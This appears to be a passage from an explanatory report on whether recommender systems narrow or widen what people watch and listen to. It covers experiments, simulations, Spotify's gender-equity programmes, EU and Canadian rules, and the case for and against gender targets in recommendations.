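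The average user watched about 1.8 of the 250 control films, 2.0 of the survey-only films and 4.0 of the films eligible for recommendation. Reminding people that a film existed therefore had little effect, while making it eligible for recommendation doubled the chance that they would watch it. This is good evidence that recommendations changed what people chose. The comparison may overstate how much recommendations added to total viewing, because time spent watching recommended films left less time for control films.

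People's beliefs about films help to explain which ones they watch. Among the survey-only films, each extra star a user expected to give a film was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher chance of watching it. The chance was 3.0 points lower at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest, about the same difference as a 2.7-star drop in expected rating. These are correlations, but they show how recommendations could either widen or narrow a person's choices.

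Suppose Ana watches mostly thrillers. She expects to give a certain thriller 3.5 stars, with an uncertainty of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. She expects to give a musical 4 stars, but her uncertainty is 0.6 because she has seen few musicals. Compared with the thriller, the musical gains 0.55 points for its higher expected rating (0.5 × 1.1) and loses 1.2 points for the extra uncertainty (0.4 × 3.0), so Ana is less likely to watch it even though she expects to like it more.

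If a recommendation lowered her uncertainty about the musical to 0.3, the musical would lose only 0.3 points and score higher than the thriller, so her range would widen. If the system recommended the thriller instead, she would probably watch it and become surer about other thrillers, and musicals would fall further behind. Aridor and colleagues found that users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already seen. This could also explain why the ignorers in the earlier study narrowed their viewing without following recommendations.

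The experiment measured much smaller changes than Ana's. When users were completely uncertain about a film, recommending it lowered their uncertainty by only about 0.02. The true effect may be larger, because the follow-up survey left out films that people had gone on to watch, and recommendations were most likely to have changed their minds about those films. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user would open its details page from about 1% to 6%. The experiment did not test whether people's viewing became more or less varied overall.

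### How early sales can decide a market

The fear that everyone will end up with the same titles comes from the feedback loop. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, reduced the loop to a market with two products. Suppose these are films A and B, and 70% of buyers would choose A if left alone. The system recommends whichever film has sold more, or picks one at random if sales are level. Half of the buyers follow the recommendation, whatever it is. The chance that the next buyer takes A is then

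0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (chance that the system recommends A)

This is 85% when A is ahead, 60% when the films are level and 35% when B is ahead. The table shows one possible run, starting from one recorded sale each.

| Buyer | Own preference | Recommendation | Follows it? | Buys | Total sales, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B (random) | Yes | B | 1–2 |
| 2 | A | B | No | A | 2–2 |
| 3 | B | A (random) | No | B | 2–3 |
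| 4 | A | B | Yes | B | 2–4 |
| 5 | A | B | No | A | 3–4 |
| 6 | B | B | Yes | B | 3–5 |

Four of the six buyers preferred film A, but only two bought it. Film B is now two sales ahead, and the chance that A ever catches up is (0.35 ÷ 0.65)², or 29%.

Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that, over many buyers, A's share settles at 85% in about 73% of such markets and at 35% in the other 27%. With recommendations, sales are therefore about 30 points away from an even split on average (0.73 × 35 + 0.27 × 15), compared with 20 points without them.

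Measuring concentration alone can miss a second problem, which is that people buy something other than what they wanted. When A ends up with 35% of sales, 35% of all buyers in that market wanted A and bought B. Sales are still less concentrated than before, because the split is slightly more even than the original 70–30.

### Wider choices and more concentrated sales

Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a market with 50 buyers and 50 products. Buyers started with knowledge of many mainstream products and a few that suited their own taste. A recommendation made a buyer permanently aware of a product and, for that one purchase, more likely to choose it. One system recommended what similar buyers had bought most. The other did the same but gave less weight to products popular with everyone. In the table, a higher Gini index means more concentrated sales.

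| System | Gini index | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Similar buyers' favourites | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| The same, with popular products marked down | 0.74 | 1.83 |

With the second system, the average person bought a wider range of products, but total sales became slightly more concentrated. To see how this can happen, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each watched two films, six different films in all. All three then watch a seventh film that a recommender suggests. Each person's range grows from two films to three, but the most-watched film's share of viewings doubles from one in six to three in nine.

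A viewer's own experience is therefore poor evidence about the whole audience. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), an essay that popularised the simulation's results, uses them to answer people who say that Netflix has broadened their viewing. They may be right, even if Netflix is broadening everyone's viewing towards the same films.

The simulated concentration came mostly from persuasion. When recommendations only made buyers aware of products, the first system raised the Gini index by 1.4% and the second lowered it by 1.4%. The MovieLens experiment suggests that real recommendations do more than raise awareness. But some of their influence in that experiment came from useful information about the film, whereas the simulation's boost was the same size regardless of how well a product suited the buyer.

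### Retraining on simulated users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, examined what happens when a system keeps learning from choices it has influenced. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived, and each user chose one item from a list that mixed new items with recommendations. Users picked the item with the highest value of

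expected enjoyment × (place in the list)^−0.8

An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as enjoyable as the first to be chosen over it.

The researchers paired each user with the one the system rated most similar and measured how much their choices overlapped. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had with an ideal recommender based on users' true tastes. If two users would share 20% of their items under ideal recommendations but share 30% under matrix factorisation, the excess is 10 percentage points.

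When the researchers trained the systems only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the systems at every step, the excess similarity kept growing under every method except random recommendations, and users did not enjoy their choices more. Users who enjoyed their choices less than they would have with ideal recommendations also tended to have become more like their nearest neighbour. This suggests that the people who lose most are those whose tastes the system describes badly.

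Users' choices could become more similar without consumption concentrating on a few items. Matrix factorisation and a method based on item descriptions made users' choices similar to a comparable degree, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less evenly across items.

The simulation by Chaney and colleagues may understate the benefits of recommendations. Its users already knew, on average, 98% of how much they would enjoy each item, so a recommender could influence them mainly by changing the order of the list. Real viewers are much less sure about films they have not seen. The simulation also kept tastes fixed, so a user could not learn to love musicals by watching one. Even without these assumptions, training a system on choices it has already influenced would remain a problem.

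### Shared artists among iTunes users

A study of real purchases found a different result. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) tested the opposite fear, that personalisation would leave people with less in common. They studied a free add-on for Apple's iTunes that suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing. The add-on could read a new user's iTunes history, so the researchers also knew what people had added to their libraries before installing it.

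The researchers compared 858 people who signed up in March 2007 with 858 people who signed up later but had similar earlier habits. The "before" period was January and February, and the "after" period was March and April.

| Group | Pairs of users with an artist in common, before | After | Gini index, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the add-on | 24% | 46% | 0.906 | 0.877 |
| Not yet using it | 20% | 20% | 0.905 | 0.908 |

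People who used the add-on came to have more in common, while their purchases became less concentrated on the most popular artists. They also bought from more artists, about 40% more on one of the study's counts and about 80% more on another.

Much of the extra overlap arose because these users added 78% more songs than before. If two people each choose two artists at random from ten, the chance that they share at least one is 38%. If they each choose five, it is more than 99%, even though no artist has become more popular than the others. Hosanagar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of songs before and after. Users were still choosing a more similar mix of artists, but the rise in shared artists relative to the other group was 10 percentage points instead of 23.

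The overlap between users' purchases was also small. The average similarity between two users rose from about 0.010 to 0.016, on a scale where 0 means no artists in common and 1 means identical purchases, so their libraries typically still had little in common.

The researchers did not assign the add-on at random, so people may have signed up just when their interest in music was growing, as the new Spotify users in the earlier comparison may have done. Matching them on their past habits cannot rule this out. The researchers also left out people who had uninstalled the add-on, who may have found its suggestions less useful.

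The result doesn't refute the 2009 simulation, because the two systems worked differently. The add-on chose similar artists mainly from information about their music and gave only about 10% of the weight to what people listened to or bought. Selling more songs therefore barely raised an artist's chance of being recommended, which made the feedback loop much weaker.

### Netflix with older and newer recommenders

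The largest recent trial comes from Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Netflix employees, reports on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the trial. Netflix did not design any of these changes to promote titles of a particular level of popularity.

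The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of plays and adding the squares. In the two-film market, a 70–30 split would score 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²), and an 85–15 split would score 0.75.

| Measure | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Total plays per person | +0.62% |
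| Hours watched per person | +0.37% |

In this trial, individuals watched a slightly wider range of titles, and viewing across the whole audience became slightly less concentrated. Recommendations and plays shifted from the most popular 5% of titles mainly to the next 45%. The least popular half gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues argue that a recommender resorts to hits when it has too little data to match a less popular title with the right viewers. Better algorithms can make these matches with less data, but the most obscure titles still don't have enough.

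The changes are small, as one would expect from two months of routine updates. A count of different titles also ignores how similar they are. Both groups had a personalised recommender throughout, so the trial shows the effect of improving a recommender rather than of having one.

The study doesn't report directors' gender. On MovieLens, films by women had far fewer ratings on average than films by men, so a shift away from the biggest hits might raise women's share of viewing. That would happen only if their films were among the moderately popular titles that gained, rather than in the half that saw no change.

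Netflix has used a model to estimate the effect of larger changes. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted the model to the viewing of two million American users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles, and predicted what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement | Engagement | Diversity of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's method about ten years earlier | −4% | Much lower |
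| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | Much lower |
| Random titles | −16% | Barely higher |

If the model is accurate, today's recommender reduces diversity very little, even compared with random suggestions, while its predecessor reduced it considerably more. Warnings based on matrix factorisation, including some from the simulations, may therefore be out of date for the most advanced services. Smaller services may still use such methods, and they have less data for improving on them.

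The model also separates the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' existing taste. People who see a title recommended are far more likely to watch it than the average person who doesn't, but Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51% of that difference to the system picking people who already wanted to watch it. They attribute another 7% to the effect that showing the title would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% to recommendations having a stronger effect on the people the system picks.

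Netflix has said that about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations, but that figure measures where people found what they watched, and they would have found much of it without recommendations. The model predicts that engagement would fall by only 16% even if suggestions were random, partly because viewers could still search for titles and continue series they had begun.

These predictions depend on the assumption that, among users and titles that look the same to the recommender, differences in what it shows are effectively random. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how often people saw different categories of title. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did. That supports its account of small changes, but nobody has tested its predictions by giving Netflix users a home page of random titles.

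### What people would have chosen otherwise

A recommender can look harmful or beneficial depending on what it is compared with. Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a list of the five best-selling products. Both of their recommenders concentrated sales more than no suggestions at all (a Gini index of 0.72) but less than the best-seller list (0.85). Likewise, in the Spotify podcast trial, personalised recommendations concentrated listening less than lists of popular podcasts did.

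The "no suggestions" baseline also favours some products over others. The simulated buyers already knew mainstream products well, as if they had seen the advertising. Real viewers without a recommender would rely on posters, reviews and friends, which also favour hits. A streaming service with thousands of titles must still show them in some order, and even alphabetical order would favour the films listed first.

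Chaney and colleagues used an ideal recommender as their standard. Comparing a system with that standard shows whether people have become more alike than their tastes justify, but no real viewer has ever had an ideal recommender. A system could fall well short of the ideal and still match people with films better than a television schedule did.

Even a randomised trial that switched off personalisation for some subscribers would miss part of its effect. Suppose Ben loses his recommendations but Ana keeps hers. If Netflix recommends a series to Ana and she tells Ben about it, he may watch it too. This would make the two groups' viewing look similar, so the trial would underestimate the recommender's influence on both groups.

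A service could reduce this problem by randomising whole towns instead of individuals, so that most of a person's friends would have the same version. Researchers could then compare how varied each resident's viewing was, how much residents' viewing overlapped, and how much of it went to the biggest hits. They would need many towns, because local tastes differ and a football final or film festival could affect viewing across a whole town. The trial would also have to last long enough for people to find other ways of choosing, because people who lose a familiar home page may watch old favourites for the first few weeks.

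## Platform programmes and laws meant to widen exposure

Companies and governments have tried to widen exposure without waiting for trials. In 2018 the vodka brand Smirnoff and Spotify launched the Smirnoff Equalizer, a tool that showed Spotify users how much of their listening was to women artists. The tool compared the numbers of men and women a user had played in the previous six months, according to *Smirnoff and Spotify debut new technology*, an announcement by Smirnoff's owner, Diageo. The tool then made a personal playlist with equal numbers of each, and a slider let the user add more women. According to Marketing Dive, it ran through that summer in six countries, including the United States, Great Britain and Mexico.

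Dentsu, an advertising group that worked on the campaign, reports that 604,000 people visited the tool and that it created more than 193,000 playlists, so at most about a third of visitors made one. Dentsu also claims a 52% increase in "female artists streamed", but doesn't explain whose streams it measured or over what period. If someone went from playing 10 women and 40 men to playing 15 women and 60 men, the number of women would rise by half while their share stayed at 20%. Dentsu's results also include a 113% increase in people who believed that Smirnoff made a difference to gender bias in music, which is a benefit to the brand.

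Listeners had to seek out the Equalizer, and neither company's description mentions any change to Spotify's ordinary recommendations.

### Pelly's test of the main playlists

In June 2018 the journalist Liz Pelly published a test of the playlists that Spotify promoted most. For a month, Pelly listened almost exclusively to these playlists and noted the artists' gender. Pelly's figures in the table come from The Independent's *Spotify featured playlists use far more male artists than female*. The last column shows how often Aguiar and colleagues found a woman as the first-named artist on the same playlists between May and December 2017.

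| Playlist | Led by women (Pelly) | Women and men together (Pelly) | Woman named first (Aguiar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits | 20% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| New Music Friday | 20.3% | 9% | – |
| ¡Viva Latino! | 24% | 3% | 12% |
| Rock This | 9% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Hot Country | 7.8%, including songs that featured a woman | – | – |
| RapCaviar | One song all month | – | 6.1% |

The two counts differ partly because Pelly put collaborations between women and men in a separate category. Pelly also followed the playlists for only a month, and women's share of ¡Viva Latino! was twice as high in that month as in the earlier data.

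Pelly called many of the playlists "staggeringly male-dominated", which is a fair description of what listeners heard. Whether this shows bias by Spotify's editors depends on the baseline used for comparison. Women made roughly a fifth of new songs on Spotify. In the 2017 data, Today's Top Hits was above that share, while the rap and rock playlists were far below it, which could be partly because few women record in those genres.

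Pelly's results also show how little the Equalizer could do. It relied on listeners to correct their own habits, while the playlists that Spotify promoted most heavily reinforced those habits. Lifehacker Australia notes that the gender imbalance can carry over into Discover Weekly.

### EQUAL after five years

Spotify began a larger programme, EQUAL, on International Women's Day 2021. Its staff choose women as "ambassadors", feature them on playlists and billboards, and run events. In 2026 the programme added its first ambassadors for podcasts and audiobooks.

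According to Spotify, EQUAL has supported more than 1,400 artists in over 40 markets, and they have had more than 50 billion editorial streams. *Spotify holt für 5. Geburtstag von "Equal" badmómzjay an Bord* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) defines these as plays from playlists that Spotify curates. The total averages about 36 million streams per artist, but just over 200 ambassadors in Latin America received 17 billion of them, or about 85 million each, while the other artists averaged roughly 28 million.

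Artists in Spotify's EQUAL programme averaged 1.1 million editorial streams in their first month. For 1,400 artists, that is about 1.5 billion streams. One Spotify post presents this figure as the programme's total, but according to another it covers only first months.

None of these figures measures EQUAL's effect. Halsey, the most-streamed ambassador of 2025, would have been on Spotify's playlists anyway. Suppose a less famous singer had 900,000 editorial streams in the month before she joined and 1.1 million in the month after. The programme could have added at most 200,000, and fewer if she had just released an album. Spotify could estimate the effect by choosing a year's ambassadors in advance and randomly assigning them to join in March or September. All of them would still take part, and until then the September group would show what happens without the programme.

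Wider trends don't show whether EQUAL has helped either. That Eric Alper's *Spotify Champions Equity in Music*, which repeats Spotify's figures, calls EQUAL a "game-changer" and reports that women made up 18% of artists who earned at least $1 million on Spotify in 2024, up from 14% in 2017. But EQUAL did not exist for the first four of those years, and the figures don't show how much of the rise came after it began.

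Spotify's anniversary announcements describe playlists, marketing and events but mention no change to the recommender, so EQUAL seems to add playlists without altering the algorithm. Its playlists can still influence recommendations indirectly, through the feedback loop. But people who open a playlist of music by women probably already listen to more women than average. Listeners who never open one will notice a difference only if women also gain places in the playlists and recommendations they do use.

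### The right to switch personalisation off

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some control over recommenders. Article 27, which applies to online platforms generally, requires them to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and how users can change those criteria. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from where the content appears.

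Article 38 of the EU Digital Services Act applies only to the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommenders must have an option that does not use profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes this option as, roughly, a version without personalisation. Article 27 does not require platforms to offer more than one way of ordering content.

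The table shows which services relevant to music, films and games are on the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026. The January date comes from Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

| Service | Monthly EU users, in millions | Must offer an option without profiling? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 416.6 | Yes |
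| Google Play | 284.6 | Yes |
| Amazon Store | 181.3 | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 | By January 2027 |
| TikTok | 135.9 | Yes |
| Apple's App Store | 123 | Yes |
| Roblox | 46.6 | By January 2027 |
| Spotify, Deezer, Netflix, Steam | Not on the list | No |

Most of the services that researchers have studied for gender bias in music, films and games are therefore outside Article 38. Article 27 probably covers parts of Spotify and Steam, because both publish material from other people, such as podcasts and game reviews. It is less likely to cover Netflix, which selects its own catalogue. Spotify publishes the criteria it considers most significant, which is the kind of explanation Article 27 requires.

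The EU's Digital Services Act does not specify what should replace a personalised feed. TikTok replaces it with popular videos from the user's area and around the world, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, objects that people who switch off YouTube's recommendations get a blank screen and lose their watch history. It filed a formal complaint in March 2026, arguing that the option is also too hard to find.

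Switching personalisation off may not widen what someone comes across. In the Spotify podcast trial, lists of popular podcasts concentrated listening more than personalised lists did. A feed of popular songs would show the same songs to a woman and a man in the same place, which would remove stereotyping based on their own data. It could still contain few women artists, which Article 38 would not address.

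Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people use the option. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Commission sought outside experts to help it find out how often people switch. In a 2024 survey, 61% of respondents wanted profiling-based recommender systems turned off, according to People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*. This only hints at demand, because the publisher campaigns against these systems, the question was about social media, and people who dislike profiling in principle may still keep a playlist they enjoy.

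Even a low usage figure would be hard to interpret if the non-profiled feed is inconvenient to choose. Facebook and Instagram used to return people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered their owner, Meta, to remember Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to find. Meta changed the apps in January 2026, and an appeal court upheld the order that March. As Fabbri explains, Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which could allow it to restore the old design. Comparing how many people switched feeds before and after the change, in the Netherlands and in a neighbouring country, would show how much the old design had reduced switching.

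### Rules for domestic and local-language work

Some laws require services to offer or promote certain works. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, revised in 2018, requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works and to give those works prominence. Countries exempt services with small audiences or low turnover. The directive does not cover music streaming or games. The European Commission must evaluate the rules by 19 December 2026.

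Canada's Online Streaming Act, which became law in April 2023, brought streaming services under the country's broadcasting regulator. The regulator can set conditions on how easily people can find Canadian programmes, but it cannot require a particular algorithm. In 2024 it ordered large services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue into funds for domestic work, and several companies challenged the order in court. At the end of 2025, the regulator was still considering what else to require of music services.

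Quebec's law on discoverability, introduced as Bill 109 in May 2025, aims to make French-language work easier to find on music and video platforms. It leaves the required amounts of French-language content to later regulations. Decisions during 2026 may have changed the rules in both Canada and Quebec.

Australia shows why governments consider such rules for music. The Point's *Spotify Wrapped is a stitch-up for Australian artists* (2026) reports that Australian songwriters' share of audio streaming there fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in the last financial year, and by 37.5% over five years. An official at the songwriters' royalty body warns that the share could be 5% in 2031. Another fall of 37.5% would bring it to 5.3%.

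The Point blames algorithms that can sort music by language but not by country. It cites research by Will Page, formerly Spotify's chief economist, showing that artists do well at home in countries with their own language. People who play Danish songs are mostly Danish, so a recommender that looks for similar listeners will find more Danish songs for them. But it will group an Australian rock fan with American listeners, who are far more numerous.

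The explanation is plausible, but algorithms can take account of country. Spotify lists listeners' location among its inputs, and a service could label artists by nationality. The fall in Australia's share may also have other causes, such as how record companies spend their marketing budgets.

### What a gender rule would have to add

None of these laws sets a share for work by women. Women artists are closer to the Australians' position than the Danes', because they have no separate audience for a recommender to find. In McDonald's Spotify figures, even women listeners played women and mixed groups in less than a third of their streams. To increase women artists' exposure, a service would have to use artists' gender directly.

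A rule promoting songs by women would first have to define which songs count. Canadian radio has traditionally solved a similar problem for nationality with a points system. A song generally qualifies as Canadian if it meets two of four conditions about its music, lyrics, performer and place of performance. A comparable test for gender would exclude many songs sung by women, because few songwriters and producers are women.

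Even when only performers count, women's share of streams depends heavily on the definition used. For the same 6,650 songs, Aguiar and colleagues found a share of 12.4% if every named artist had to be female, and 31.8% if one of the first two was enough. A service could meet a 30% target under the second definition without changing anything.

The target would need a baseline. Aguiar and colleagues cite official US figures in which women are 37.7% of musicians and singers, well above their share of new songs on Spotify. They also warn against simply using population share as the baseline. Black Americans were 13.4% of the US population but about 31.5% of performers on the Hot 100 from 2012 to 2017, and few people would take this as evidence of industry bias against other groups.

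Finally, lawmakers would have to decide what to count. A catalogue quota works for Netflix, which decides what to license and commission. It makes little sense for Spotify, where almost anyone can release a song through a distributor and the scarce resource is attention. Counting places in recommendations would be better, but a service could comply by putting women at the bottom. Suppose women have the last three places in a list of ten, and 30% of listeners give up after each song. The chance that someone reaches the song in place n is 0.7ⁿ⁻¹, so women's share of the songs people reach is

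(0.7⁷ + 0.7⁸ + 0.7⁹) ÷ (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹) = 0.18 ÷ 3.24 = 5.6%

The list would meet a 30% quota while giving women less than 6% of the attention. A useful rule would therefore have to measure exposure by position. Only the service can observe that exposure in full, so a regulator would need access to its data.

### Spotify's exclusion of AI personas

Spotify has already shown that it can use a fact about artists to decide whom it recommends. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI-generated* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced a policy on "AI Personas", profiles whose artist appears to be an AI-generated person. Spotify's statement says that by default it "will not include AI Personas in any editorial or algorithmic recommendations". Listeners can still search for these artists, and if they follow one, its music can appear in their recommendations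 again.

Artists can declare that they are AI Personas. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, starting with those with larger audiences, and looks for photorealistic images and other signs of an invented identity. Artists can appeal against a label. The policy depends on who the artist appears to be, not on how they made the music, so a real singer who uses AI to write songs is unaffected.

The exclusion applies even to songs a listener would love. Spotify justifies it by saying that its programming should promote "authentic artists building careers in music". The company is therefore willing to put its view of which artists deserve support ahead of its predictions of what listeners will like, and it can do so in editors' playlists and algorithms at once.

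This makes it hard for Spotify to argue that a gender target is technically impossible or that its recommendations only reflect taste. It doesn't show that a target would be a good idea. Removing a small class of profiles is much simpler than giving a large group a particular share of exposure, and invented personas, unlike real artists, have no claim to equal treatment.

### Arguments over gender targets

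In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) argues that listeners' behaviour alone should decide what a service recommends, and opposes the AI policy for that reason. On this view, the algorithm can bury a song if everybody skips it after a few seconds, but otherwise the artist's identity should not matter. The same reasoning would rule out a gender target.

But listeners can skip only the songs they are shown, and they may never find out whether they would have liked the others. A service also can't always predict which song someone would prefer. If it predicts a 62% chance that a listener will finish a man's song and a 61% chance for a woman's, the difference may be smaller than its usual error, and the listener loses almost nothing if it chooses the woman's song. The autonomy objection grows stronger as the gap in predicted enjoyment widens. Re-ranking on Last.fm also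 lost more accuracy as the size of the shift grew, so a small adjustment is easier to defend than an even split. A service could also explain the adjustment and let people switch it off, in the spirit of Article 38.

Men could object that a target treats them unequally. Places in a list are limited, so men would lose some. If women held 300 of 1,000 places instead of 250, their exposure would grow by 20% and men's would shrink by 6.7%. The most popular men would keep their places, while the men who dropped out would be lesser-known ones near the cut-off, who had gained least from any earlier bias.

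The strength of this objection depends on the target. In McDonald's figures, women and mixed groups had a smaller share of Discover Weekly than of the music people chose for themselves. Closing that gap would remove a disadvantage that the product seems to have added, and men would lose only the places they had beyond their share of listeners' own choices. A 50% target would go far beyond those choices, so its supporters would have to argue instead that women deserve compensation for barriers in education, record deals and radio. A uniform target could also favour women where they already have an advantage, as Aguiar and colleagues' estimates suggest they had on Today's Top Hits.

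A target also requires someone to record artists' gender. Existing labels contain errors and gaps, and even accurate ones could cause harm. Some musicians do not want to disclose their gender, and a label could reveal that an artist is transgender. Spotify's process for AI personas would be a poor model, because inspecting photographs and overruling musicians about their gender would be far more intrusive than checking whether a person exists.

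Artists could instead declare their gender voluntarily and keep it off their public profiles. Women who didn't declare theirs would miss out on any boost, and a few men might falsely declare themselves women to get it. A service that only wanted to audit its recommendations could use the declarations for overall statistics without changing any artist's position, which would avoid both problems.

Part of the charge of tokenism is that a service could meet its target by promoting the same few stars, like the three singers who dominate women's airplay on country radio. One safeguard would be to also count how many different women get a minimum amount of exposure. Another would be to limit how much any one artist contributes to the target.

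The second part is about respect. Listeners who think a woman is on a playlist because of her gender may take her music less seriously, and one of the Dutch musicians resented being treated as helpless for much the same reason. EQUAL is open to this criticism because it presents its artists as women first. A small adjustment to ordinary recommendations would avoid it, since a woman's song would appear between two others. But hiding the adjustment to spare women the stigma would make the autonomy objection worse, because listeners cannot object to a change they don't know about. Publishing the policy without marking individual songs would be a reasonable compromise, though some listeners would still wonder which songs had benefited.
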